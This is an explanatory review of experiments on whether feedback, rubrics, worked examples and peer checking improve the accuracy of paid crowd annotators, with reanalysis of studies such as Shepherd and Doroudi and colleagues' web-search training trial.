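# Experimental evidence that feedback improves crowdsourced annotation accuracy

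## What counts as feedback and how its effect is measured

Crowdsourced annotation is the practice of paying many people, usually online and by the task, to label, rate or compare items of data. The people who do the labelling are called annotators or crowd workers, and whoever posts and pays for the task is the requester. A task may be as small as deciding whether a product review contains a complaint, and a worker may do hundreds in a sitting. Researchers and companies use the labels to train and test AI systems, so errors in the labels affect both training and testing.

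Feedback here means information that an annotator receives about how their work compares with a standard, such as an expert's opinion, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a correct answer that the requester already has. Instructions that a worker reads before starting are not feedback, because there is no work yet to compare. Gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones, count as feedback when workers see the correct answers and their own scores (known as visible gold), but not when the requester only uses them to weed out careless workers. Worked examples and other people's answers are borderline cases, because the annotator has to make the comparison alone.

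### Who the workers are and what they hear

For two decades the best-known marketplace for this work was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which launched in 2005 and supplied labour for both research and AI projects, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). It closed on September 30, 2026, so nobody can rerun the older experiments on the site where they took place. Other platforms remain, including Prolific. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used Prolific workers, paid at $12 an hour. All were from the US or UK, spoke English as a first language, had some college education and held approval ratings of 95 to 100 percent.

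Many workers earn much less than that. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a large share of the workers had made under $10 in the previous three months, and some described waiting more than a month for a payment to clear. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid tier of AI training work that draws in laid-off professionals, writers and people with new advanced degrees. The 160 US workers surveyed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, fall somewhere between, with a reported median of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which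 may have favoured people with complaints, but even if the true share lacking training were much lower, feedback could still help many workers.

Most crowd workers get very little feedback. On Mechanical Turk, a requester had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, after which it was approved automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, called this a "single bit of feedback", and it often arrived days late. It is also hard to interpret, because some requesters accept everything and others reject honest work, according to *Boomerang* (2019), a paper on reputation systems for these platforms. Workers on Mechanical Turk had no way to contest a refusal to pay. An acceptance could therefore mean that the work was good or that nobody had looked at it. Rejections are a small share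 of all work, but a rejected worker often has to write to the requester to find out what went wrong, according to *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021).

The reasons for this are mostly economic. A task lasts seconds or minutes, and then the worker moves on to someone else's. By the time a requester writes a careful comment, the worker may have forgotten the item and may never do another like it. Requesters also have cheaper ways to protect themselves. They can combine several workers' answers to the same question, or choose workers in advance with the entry requirements and trial tasks that *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) documents. They can also screen workers by approval rating, which summarizes past accept-or-reject decisions but doesn't teach workers anything.

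*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), which draws on a workshop of more than 30 experienced managers at Bloomberg, recommends written feedback on errors, both during training and afterwards. It also notes that crowd workers, unlike a contracted vendor's staff or a firm's own employees, learn the job from written instructions and are hard to supervise individually. It is hard to tell how often researchers go beyond instructions, because papers often leave out whether and how annotators were trained. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found this in an audit of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025.

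### Timing, detail and source

Dow and colleagues classified feedback by when it arrives, how detailed it is and who gives it. They built a system called Shepherd to send workers comments during a job.

The timing of feedback matters because workers soon forget the items they labeled. For example, a worker sorting bird photographs might label a young starling as a thrush. If the correction appears before the next photograph, the worker still remembers which markings were misleading and may see another starling within minutes. If it arrives with Friday's payment, the worker no longer remembers the bird. Immediate feedback requires a person or program to check the work as fast as it comes in.

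Feedback varies in its level of detail. Suppose a worker labels the post "Great, another two-hour delay" as positive. The requester could reply that the batch is rejected, that 17 of its 20 labels were right, or that this post is negative because the writer is being sarcastic. Only the last reply contains something the worker can apply to a different post, but it also takes the most effort to write. A rubric is a compromise because its author writes the criteria once for everybody but can't foresee every mistake.

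Feedback can come from an expert, another worker, an answer key or the annotator. If the task is to mark the sentences in medical abstracts that report a side effect, a doctor would be the obvious person to check the work. But experts tend to underestimate how hard a task is for novices, and may explain it in words that novices don't know. Other crowd workers are cheaper and more numerous, but they are wrong more often. Self-assessment, in which annotators check their finished work against a rubric, doesn't require a second person.

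Experiments seldom vary one of these while holding the others fixed, though in principle a requester can. In Shepherd, for instance, workers who received expert feedback also got free-text suggestions that the self-assessing workers did not, so a difference between the two groups could come from the source of the feedback or its level of detail.

### Four reasons the labels might improve

If labels improve after a requester starts sending feedback, the improvement could have several quite different causes. It matters which, because the requester could bring about some of them more cheaply by other means.

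Feedback may only lead the worker to correct the item at hand. A worker who is told that their "yes" was wrong on a yes-or-no question will revise it to the right answer, whether or not they understand why. To measure this effect, an experimenter compares each worker's revised answers with their originals, preferably using a judge who does not know which is which. Dow and colleagues hired a copy editor for this and shuffled the versions. Such corrections can be worth paying for when the work is a paragraph of prose, but usually not when it is a simple label, because a checker who knows that the label is wrong generally has the right one already.

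Most people who recommend feedback want workers to learn from it. Learning shows only on new items that workers answer without help. The right comparison is with workers who labelled the same number of items without feedback, since practice alone can improve performance. A score that rises during the session, while workers are still receiving feedback, is weaker evidence of learning because the feedback may only be keeping them alert.

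People may take more care when they believe somebody is checking their work, out of pride or fear for their pay. Dow and colleagues suggested both as possible reasons for the extra revisions that their expert's comments prompted. This effect can be isolated by adding a group whose members know their work is being checked but receive no information about the results. This group's gain over an unchecked group comes from effort, and any further gain in a group that receives feedback comes from the information. If unchecked workers label 70 percent of new items correctly, checked but uninformed workers 73 percent and workers with feedback 78 percent, then three of the eight percentage points come from checking and five from the content of the feedback. This comparison works only if both checked groups still expect checks during the final test.

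Finally, the average can rise without any individual getting better, because weaker workers leave. If half of 100 workers are 90 percent accurate and the other half are 60 percent accurate, the average is 75 percent. If 25 of the weaker workers then quit because feedback annoys or discourages them, the average among those who remain is 80 percent. This loss of participants between assignment and measurement, called attrition, is a concern in crowd experiments because workers can quit with one click. In Shepherd, 47 percent of workers dropped out without feedback, compared with 61 percent with expert comments and 78 percent with self-assessment. Dow and colleagues called for later experiments to separate learning from dropout.

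Analysing everyone assigned to each condition, including those who left, avoids this problem, but it is difficult because people who left produced no final answers to score. An experimenter can pay them to come back for the test, or measure everyone's accuracy before the feedback begins and check whether those who left were less accurate. The reason for the gain matters even to a requester who only wants a clean dataset, because if departures explain it, a short entrance test would probably have achieved the same thing without anyone writing comments.

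### Accuracy, agreement and effect size

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the accepted correct answer. An annotator who gets 164 of 200 reviews right has an accuracy of 82 percent. If feedback raises the number of correct answers to 172, accuracy rises by four percentage points, to 86 percent, and the number of errors falls from 36 to 28, or by 22 percent. Both figures correctly describe the same improvement, but the 22 percent drop in errors sounds larger.

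Many tasks have no answer key, and there researchers fall back on agreement, which is how often annotators give the same answer as each other or as an expert. Raw agreement can flatter. Say two annotators agree on 82 of 100 reviews, and each of them marks 90 of the 100 as "no complaint". Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would also agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

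kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is zero in this case. If both annotators had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and agreement on the same 82 reviews would give a kappa of 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and also works with more than two annotators and with missing answers. In a study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, people who extracted details of annotation practice from papers reached an alpha of 0.585 with one another.

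Higher agreement between annotators does not always mean higher accuracy, though. Two annotators who both take sarcasm literally will agree perfectly about sarcastic posts and be wrong every time, and feedback that spreads one person's misreading to a whole workforce will increase agreement. The standard used to judge accuracy can also be unreliable. In Shepherd, the expert and the copy editor reached a weighted kappa of only 0.41 when they rated the same pieces of writing.

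To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert results to an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If workers with feedback average 74 percent and workers without it average 70 percent, and the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.4. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same improvement gives a d of 0.2. An effect size can therefore be converted to percentage points only if the standard deviation is known.

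### What research on feedback in general would predict

Psychologists had studied feedback for most of a century before crowdsourced annotation began. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), the standard summary of that research, is a meta-analysis, meaning it statistically pools earlier studies. It covers 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who did not, with a total of 23,663 observations. On average, feedback helped, with a d of 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average person with feedback ahead of about 66 percent of people without it.

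In more than a third of the comparisons, however, the people with feedback did worse. Some of that must be noise, because the comparisons average only 39 observations each. A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests that if the true effect were 0.41 everywhere, samples of that size would show a negative effect about one time in ten. The mix of study sizes could raise that rate, but it is far below one in three, so it seems very likely that some feedback does harm.

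The finding contradicted a settled belief, which Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in their shorter account, *Feedback Interventions*, trace partly to an influential 1956 review that ignored inconvenient results. One of these results came from a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were correct, much as visible gold does for annotators. The device improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, including Russian vocabulary.

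Kluger and DeNisi explain the effects of feedback in terms of attention. People adjust their behaviour to close the gap between it and a standard, but their attention is limited, so only the gaps they notice affect what they do. Feedback changes which gaps they notice. It can direct attention to the details of the task, to the task as a whole or to the self ("am I any good at this?"). The closer attention moves to the self, the less feedback helps, because worrying about oneself uses mental capacity that the task needs and stirs up feelings that interfere with it. This would explain why praise and harsh criticism both weakened the effect of feedback. Clear goals set beforehand strengthened it. News of success and news of failure did not differ in their average effect. Kluger and DeNisi explain this separately, suggesting that people may react to a gap in two ways at once, one that depends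 only on its size and one that depends on whether they beat the standard or fell short of it.

Feedback also worked better on simple and familiar tasks than on complex ones, so Kluger and DeNisi remarked that the people who need it most may benefit least. They acknowledged that they could not say which features of a task matter, and that the 1998 account covers motivation but not learning. Later work has not settled these questions. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, pooled 116 interventions that delivered instructional feedback digitally and also found an average effect of 0.41. *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) concludes that research on workplace feedback does not yet show coherent, cumulative progress.

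Online crowd work such as Mechanical Turk did not exist in 1996, so none of the 607 comparisons involved it. Applied to annotation, the theory would predict that an unexplained rejection, which threatens a worker's pay and standing, helps less than a note explaining why a post is sarcastic. It would also predict larger gains on short, familiar labelling tasks than on long, difficult judgments. Kluger and DeNisi advised anyone planning to use feedback to test whether it works before relying on it.

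## Expert comments and self-assessment

In the Shepherd experiment, Dow and colleagues asked workers to write reviews of products they owned, and compared expert comments, self-assessment and no feedback. The workers did no labelling, so the results are only indirect evidence about annotation. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites Shepherd among the works supporting its claim that self-assessment and expert feedback are "proven" ways to help annotators.

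### How the Shepherd experiment worked

Over seven days in May 2011, 207 Mechanical Turk workers wrote reviews for the experiment. A little over half were in the United States and about a third in India. Each worker chose six product categories out of twenty, read instructions that included examples of good and bad reviews, and wrote six reviews for a total of $1.50. Dow and colleagues paid everyone who finished, regardless of the quality of their reviews, and assigned workers to the three conditions in rotation as they arrived.

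Workers in the no-feedback condition went straight from one review to the next. After each review, those in the self-assessment condition filled in a rubric with ten checkboxes for features of a good review ("I compared this product to others") and an overall score from 1 to 9. They could then edit the review. In the expert condition, a member of the research team filled in the same rubric and added free-text comments while the worker wrote the next review. Workers read each assessment before starting another review, so they saw comments on their first review only after writing their second. They could also go back and edit their work.

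The same researcher rated every review in all three conditions without knowing which condition it came from. These ratings covered only the unedited versions. Comparing final versions would have been unfair to workers without feedback, who had no chance to edit. The researcher could see on screen whether a review was a worker's first or fifth, and might have expected later ones to be better. But as Dow and colleagues point out, that expectation would have applied to all three conditions, so it can't explain a difference between them.

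### Ratings and revisions

The average rating was 5.69 with no feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. By a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations, the gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation for expert feedback and half for self-assessment.

Ratings rose by 0.25 points per review with self-assessment, which would add up to 1.25 points between the first review and the sixth. With expert feedback they rose by 0.10 points per review, though this trend could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Without feedback they were flat (−0.03 per review), so practice alone evidently did not make people better at this task within six reviews.

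The other three measures of quality showed no significant difference between conditions. One was the number of checkboxes that the researcher ticked (p = 0.17). The other two came from hundreds of other crowd workers, whom Dow and colleagues paid two cents per review to apply the same rubric. After discarding assessments that took under 20 seconds, they used the remaining 2,229 to compare the crowd's overall ratings (p = 0.40) and checkbox counts (p = 0.24). The crowd agreed poorly with the expert (weighted kappa = 0.20), so noise could have hidden a small but real difference.

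Workers revised 56.5 percent of their reviews after an expert's assessment and 24.8 percent after their own. (The number of revised reviews implies that these percentages include some workers left out of the quality comparison, but they fit well with the average change in length among the analysed workers.) The copy editor who compared versions afterwards gave the originals an average of 5.58 and the revisions 5.87. The expert's extra effort led to more rewriting and longer reviews than self-assessment did, but the revisions did not improve detectably more.

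Workers were poor judges of their own reviews. They gave themselves an average of 7.9, 1.8 points above the expert's rating of the same work, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated (0.20). A requester who used self-ratings to pick out the good reviews would do little better than picking at random. Self-assessment could still help, because a worker can rate a review far too highly and yet notice that it never mentions the price.

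### How well the result holds up

Dow and colleagues tested the difference between the three average ratings with an F-test, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. They report F = 3.02, with 2 and 102 degrees of freedom, and p < 0.05. With these degrees of freedom there is an exact formula for p:

p = (1 + 2F/102)^(−51) = (1 + 6.04/102)^(−51) ≈ 0.053

The formula gives a p-value of 0.053 for the main result, slightly above 0.05, whereas the published value is 0.049. For the checkbox counts it gives 0.17, which matches the published figure, so the error seems to be confined to the main result. The difference between 0.053 and 0.049 matters little, but it means the evidence was borderline to begin with.

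The pairwise tests look stronger (t = 2.48 for expert feedback against none and t = 3.35 for self-assessment against none), but they treat each review as an independent observation. The first comparison has 222 degrees of freedom with only 85 workers, so it must count several reviews by the same person separately. A fluent writer will tend to write six good reviews, so the sixth adds less information than a review by someone new.

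How much this matters depends on how similar each worker's reviews are to one another, which the published figures don't show. If each worker contributed five reviews and the correlation between any two of them was 0.4, the variance of the averages would be 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 times as large as the tests assume, and the t values would shrink by a factor of about 1.6. The t value for expert feedback would drop to about 1.5, which is not significant, and the one for self-assessment to about 2.1, which is barely significant. The overall F-test did account for repeated reviews by the same worker, so its p-value of 0.053 is more reliable.

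A bigger concern is who was in the comparison. Only 105 of the 207 participants made it into the analysis, and the losses were very uneven:

| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who entered | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Plagiarists | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Workers whose reviews the expert didn't reach in time | 12 | 27 | 13 |
| Early dropouts | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Workers in the analysis | 49 | 20 | 36 |
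| Share in the analysis | 73% | 30% | 49% |

Dow and colleagues removed workers who left before feedback could have affected their writing, which meant before completing two reviews with self-assessment and three with expert feedback. That is reasonable for each of those groups alone, but they applied no such rule to the no-feedback group, so the zero early dropouts listed for it doesn't mean that nobody quit. A worker there who wrote one careless review and left was still counted, while a similar worker in the expert group was removed. If early quitters write worse reviews than others, this favours feedback. The effect on the averages may be small, since such a worker contributes only one or two of the no-feedback group's 240 reviews. Using the same cutoff for all three groups would have avoided the problem.

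The expert's missed assessments are harder to understand. Dow and colleagues attribute them to breaks in the work, which should have affected all conditions about equally. Instead, the missed assessments removed a disproportionate number of self-assessing workers, 27 of 67. According to a chi-squared calculation that is not in the paper, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand times. The self-assessment condition had the highest average rating, but that average is based on 20 people, fewer than a third of those who entered the condition.

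### What the rubric might explain

Dow and colleagues had expected expert feedback to help more than self-assessment, but they found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.18). This doesn't show that they work equally well, because the reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval running from a 0.1-point advantage for the expert to a 0.8-point advantage for self-assessment. Allowing for repeated reviews by the same worker would widen the interval.

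If the two do have similar effects, the obvious explanation is that both groups used the same rubric. Somebody who knew what makes a good product review had already put most of that knowledge into its ten checkboxes. A worker who sees an empty box next to "compared this product to others" learns what to add next time, whether the worker or an expert left it empty. The expert added free-text comments, a more realistic score and the feeling of being watched. Self-assessing workers saw the rubric one review earlier and had to apply it themselves, whereas they might only have skimmed an expert's assessment. Reviewing other workers' solutions could help for a similar reason.

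Asking workers to reconsider an answer without a rubric has brought no gain, which also fits this explanation. However, all three groups had read the rubric's main points in their instructions, so the benefit would have to come from using the criteria repeatedly. Also, if workers were learning the rubric, the checkbox counts of criteria met should have risen more clearly than any other measure, and they didn't. An experiment could settle the matter by giving some workers expert comments without a rubric, and others a rubric without comments. Shepherd had only the second group.

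### Expert feedback on difficult test questions

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a larger randomised trial on Mechanical Turk, also with a writing task. Workers read a passage and wrote multiple-choice questions meant to be hard for an AI model but answerable by careful human readers. Each of the four conditions produced about 1,500 questions.

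Workers in the baseline condition wrote questions without any training or feedback. In the expert condition, they first took a tutorial, and the best 60 percent went on to three practice rounds. After each round, three experts graded at least four questions per worker with a rubric that covered ambiguity, difficulty, creativity and whether the wrong answers were tempting. The top 80 percent stayed on and received a bonus and a message that compared their scores with the average, quoted any ambiguous questions and listed their best and worst ones. Only the questions from a final round counted.

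Nangia and colleagues measured difficulty by how far people outscored a model. They concentrated on questions that every human checker answered the same way, because unclear questions can also be hard. On those, people beat RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, by 13.9 percentage points in the expert condition and 7.0 in the baseline. For a second model, UnifiedQA, the gaps were 6.7 and 2.9. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these figures indicate which condition produced harder questions, but not whether any of the questions would be hard for a 2026 model.

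The advantage is less consistent without that filter. Across all the questions that ten people checked, RoBERTa's gap was still larger in the expert condition (12.2 against 8.7), but UnifiedQA's was slightly smaller (3.0 against 3.3). The checkers were unanimous on 58 percent of the expert condition's questions and 71 percent of the baseline's. Some of the added difficulty may therefore have come from ambiguous questions, although people also make more mistakes on subtle ones.

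It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from feedback, because the expert condition combined feedback with a tutorial, bonuses and the repeated removal of weaker writers. Only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round. Removing weaker writers could have produced harder questions even if nobody had read the feedback.

A third condition narrows this down a little. It used the same tutorial and cut the same proportion of workers after each round, but experts graded only the first round and other crowd workers graded the rest. Its questions were easier than the expert condition's, with gaps of 9.7 points for RoBERTa and 1.4 for UnifiedQA on the unanimous ones. The largest jump in difficulty came after the expert-graded round. Experts also agreed with each other much more than the crowd graders did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 against 0.33). So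 the quality of the grading seems to matter, but better grading improves both the feedback and the choice of which workers stay.

To prompt self-assessment, Nangia and colleagues had workers in the last condition explain the reasoning behind each question in one to three sentences. This didn't make the questions clearly harder. Of the 100 explanations they read, about 48 were near-copies of others, mostly empty remarks such as that the question required good knowledge. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Shepherd, because these workers had no rubric to fill in. They could write "you need to read the whole passage" under every question without looking at the question again.

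### Explanations on labelling tasks

As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have randomly assigned paid annotators to get, or not get, an expert's written comments on their labels. The closest is in *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders* (van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), where biology students used an identification guide to name bumblebee species in photographs. After each answer, every student saw the correct species. Some also got a short software-generated explanation comparing their choice with the correct species. It listed the body parts on which the two species look alike, to show that the mistake was understandable, and then the ones on which they differ.

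In the first experiment, 48 students identified 20 photographs in a single session. By the end, those who got explanations were almost 20 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the correct answer (p < 0.01). The second experiment had 74 students and five sets of ten photographs, spread over up to two months, and the final gap was 12 points (p = 0.07). The students who saw only correct answers did not improve overall in either experiment, although in the first they got better at species that appeared more than once.

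This is better evidence of learning than Shepherd's, because each answer was either right or wrong and students gave it before seeing any feedback on that photograph. Explanations also seem to have kept students from quitting. In the longer experiment, 58 percent of the students who got explanations quit early, compared with 72 percent of the others, and van der Wal and colleagues found no sign that less accurate students were more likely to leave. In Shepherd, both kinds of feedback were associated with more dropout. But van der Wal's students had volunteered to learn about bees, which makes them very different from people labelling for money. And since every student saw the correct answers, the experiments measure the effect of adding an explanation, not the effect of feedback compared with no feedback.

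Seeing an expert's answer more often, without comments, may also help. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, McNeil, Parks and colleagues (2023) had 291 users of a medical-labelling app outline diseased skin in photographs, in competitions with cash prizes. They randomly assigned users to see the expert's outline after one image in four or one in fourteen. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match), the combined outlines of 17 users scored 0.8 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. Users did not get measurably better over their first 100 images of diseased skin, so the difference is hard to attribute to learning. More frequent checks may just have kept people careful. In the low-feedback group, combining only the outlines of the five users with the best records for each image raised the score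 to 0.8.

More recent work has returned to writing tasks. Rosenthal and colleagues spent about a year comparing two groups of annotators who wrote conversations for testing chatbots. The seven annotators inside IBM could message and meet the researchers, while the 40 at an outside firm heard from them only through an intermediary. Reviewers accepted 87 percent of the internal group's conversations and 69 percent of the external group's. But the groups differed in many ways besides feedback. IBM paid the internal annotators by the hour and the external ones per accepted conversation. The internal group also had more experience, and its members did the reviewing, so they were partly judging their own group's work.

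The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) reports a randomised study of 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants. Students revised their essays better after comments that the assistants had prepared with AI help than after comments by the assistants alone. Every student received comments, and the study measured the revised essays, not the students' next essays. Its main relevance to annotation is that similar AI help could make expert comments cheaper.

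### What expert feedback costs

Shepherd's expert spent about 60 hours on assessments, or roughly four minutes for each of the 881 unplagiarised reviews. Dow and colleagues put the cost of those reviews at about $220, or 25 cents each. At the $10 to $15 an hour they give as the going rate for a freelance writer, the expert's time would have been worth $600 to $900, about three to four times the cost of the reviews. Assessment can be cheaper when nobody is waiting for it. The copy editor, who worked afterwards, charged $80 for 380 assessments, or 21 cents each.

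In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, experts spent an average of 30 minutes per worker on grading. A question cost $1.75 in the baseline condition and $3.76 in the expert condition, or $4.23 including the experts' time. Using crowd graders cost more, at $5 per question. Nearly all the extra money went on training, and after training a question cost $1.75 again. The extra $2.48 per question comes to around $3,900 for about 1,580 questions. If the same trained workers went on to write 10,000 questions, training would add only about 39 cents to each.

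Labels are much cheaper than reviews or exam questions, which makes individual comments harder to justify. Four minutes of an expert's time at $10 an hour costs about 67 cents. If a label costs five cents, the same money buys 13 more labels, enough to have several other people check the item and a few others. A comment is worth that only if the worker then labels many similar items more accurately. Software like van der Wal and colleagues' avoids most of the expense, but somebody first has to describe every category in enough detail for a program to compare them, which is harder to do for sarcasm than for bumblebees.

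Few researchers report going to this expense. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers that introduced new datasets and found that 8 percent explicitly stated that annotators got feedback, and 18 percent that they got training. The survey assumes that both are more common than that, particularly among contractors.

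## Worked examples and reviewing other people's solutions

An expert who comments on individual work has to write new comments for each worker, but can write a worked example once for any number of workers to read. A worked example is a solved task shown with the steps that lead to the answer. Education researchers have found that novices often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving problems themselves, which they call the worked-example effect. The reverse can be true for advanced students, although examples seem to help both groups in loosely structured subjects such as legal reasoning.

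*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tests whether the effect holds for crowd workers. Its Mechanical Turk experiment is the most direct comparison of training methods for this kind of work.

### Five ways to prepare for a hard web search

Doroudi and colleagues assigned 1,872 workers in rotation to five conditions. All were in the United States and had approval ratings of at least 98 percent. They answered trivia questions that usually take several web searches, and wrote down each step, including dead ends. Four conditions began with training tasks, limited to two because some workers in a pilot had objected to three. Every worker then got the same five test questions in random order, without feedback, and could stop at any point.

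| Condition | What workers did before the test | Accuracy per test task | Accuracy per worker | Minutes per test task | Pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | 0.48 | 0.50 | 8.3 | $0 |
| Extra practice | Answered two questions | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6.7 | $2.43 |
| Gold | Answered two questions and saw the correct answer and an expert's solution after each | 0.51 | 0.52 | 6.7 | $2.44 |
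| Expert examples | Read an expert's solutions to two questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 9.6 | $0.20 |
| Checking | Checked two other workers' solutions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 9.5 | $1.00 |

Accuracy per test task counts every answer that anyone gave. Accuracy per worker is an average over the people who finished all five questions.

Expert examples did best on both measures. They raised accuracy per task by 13 percentage points over no training, which cut errors by a quarter. Doroudi and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.25 (Cohen's h, which compares proportions). This is conventionally considered small, but the training was much shorter than a typical lesson.

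Accuracy per worker differed significantly across the five conditions (p = 0.0067), but when Doroudi and colleagues compared each kind of training with none, only expert examples were significantly better. On accuracy per task, both expert examples and checking other people's solutions were significantly better than no training. However, this test treats a worker's five answers as independent, and Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, not in the paper, gives a t of about 1.8 (p ≈ 0.07) for the effect of checking on accuracy per worker. The evidence for expert examples is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence for checking is suggestive at best.

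Strictly, the worked-example effect is the advantage of studying examples over practising, and the experiment's evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. Finishers who had read examples beat finishers who had practised by six points, but the same rough method gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 14. The examples cost a twelfth as much as practice, but this comparison is a bit unfair to practice, because the $2.43 also bought answers to two questions. If the requester needed those answers anyway, the practice cost nothing extra. The dollar for checking likewise bought a review of somebody's solution. The table also leaves out the cost of having an expert write the examples, and the two in this experiment were long, at 1,271 and 1,999 characters.

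### Learning the method or learning what the requester wants

Workers who had read examples also worked harder than untrained workers, spending over a minute longer on each test question and writing notes that were about a quarter longer. When Doroudi and colleagues asked them to rate the training, they gave it 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task but only 3.25 for improving their ability to search. One wrote that the examples were very helpful for seeing "how you wanted my thought process structured".

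This suggests that some of the gain came from greater effort. A worker who has never seen a finished answer doesn't know whether the requester expects three minutes of searching or fifteen, and a long, careful solution shows how much is expected. Doroudi and colleagues had no group that could separate this effect from learning. An experimenter could create one by showing some workers a long, careful solution to an unrelated kind of task, which would convey the expected effort but no search method.

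The extra time also matters for anyone paying by the hour. Workers who had read examples gave about 3.8 correct answers per hour of testing (calculated from the table), not much more than the 3.5 of untrained workers, while those who had practised gave 4.9. More people had dropped out of the practice group by then, which may inflate its figure. A requester who pays by the question and needs each answer to be right would still choose the examples, but the added time would lower the workers' hourly pay.

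### Why a solution helped less after an attempt

Workers in the gold condition had the lowest accuracy of any trained group, even though their training seems to combine the benefits of practice and examples. They tried each training question and then saw the same expert solutions that the examples group read.

The group shown the expert's solution is best compared with the extra-practice group, because both did the same things until the solution appeared, and 19 percent of each group finished the test. The difference between their scores is therefore a fairly clean measure of the feedback's effect. The feedback group scored three points lower on both measures of accuracy. With about 70 finishers in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −11 to 5 points, so the feedback might have helped or harmed accuracy, but a gain as large as the one from reading examples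 looks unlikely.

The workers' mistakes may help explain the result. Most of the questions had to be solved in steps. In one training question, for example, workers had to identify a phrase in an invented language and the title of a Borges story before they could find the answer, and many submitted the phrase or the title instead. Doroudi and colleagues measured what share of the wrong answers on the test were intermediate answers like these. The gold group had the lowest share on all four test questions that had intermediate answers.

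Question A was easy, and one of the few common mistakes was stopping too soon and giving an intermediate answer. The gold group got 84 percent right, compared with 67 percent of untrained workers and 77 percent of those who had read examples. Most of the gold group's advantage over untrained workers came from giving fewer intermediate answers. Multiplying the published error rates by the share of errors that were intermediate answers shows that about 20 percent of untrained workers made this mistake, compared with 5 percent of the gold group. Other mistakes were almost as common in the gold group, at 11 percent compared with 13 percent.

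Question B asked for the three-word name of a freeway and had no common intermediate answer to avoid. Only 26 percent of the gold group got it right, against 43 percent of untrained workers and about half of everyone else. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that workers who had answered the training questions correctly thought they were doing well enough, and so submitted the first plausible freeway they found. This explanation is a guess, and part of the drop may be chance, since B had the most extreme result of the five questions.

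Question E gets less attention in the paper but may be more revealing. The same multiplication gives intermediate-answer rates of 28 percent for untrained workers and 12 percent for the gold group, but other mistakes rose from 43 to 63 percent. The gold group seems to have learned not to stop early, but not how to reach the final answer. Expert examples had a different effect on question C, where intermediate answers fell only slightly, from 16 to 12 percent, but other mistakes fell by more than half, from 35 to 16 percent. The pattern isn't as clear on every question, but it is what one would expect if people who read the solution first learned something about how to search.

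Doroudi and colleagues compare the gold group to students who get their homework back with solutions and look up only what they got wrong. They connect this to Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback affects only the gaps people notice. A worker who has just submitted "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" notices that it was not the final answer, but has little reason to study the expert's choice of search terms.

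The groups may also have differed because people read more when they are paid to and made to wait. Workers in the examples group had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds and received ten cents for each solution they read. The gold group could click past the same solutions at once and got nothing for reading them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that seeing a solution before trying a task is better than seeing it after. Doroudi and colleagues proposed asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, which might get them to read properly, but left this for later work.

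### Checking other workers' solutions

Checking is attractive because it requires no expert. Zhu, Dow and colleagues (2014), in *Reviewing versus Doing*, had found that on subjective tasks such as brainstorming, workers improved more by reviewing others' work than by doing additional tasks themselves. But the advantage almost disappeared on web searches with definite answers. Workers who checked two solutions got 55 percent of test questions right, while those who answered two extra questions got 54 percent right.

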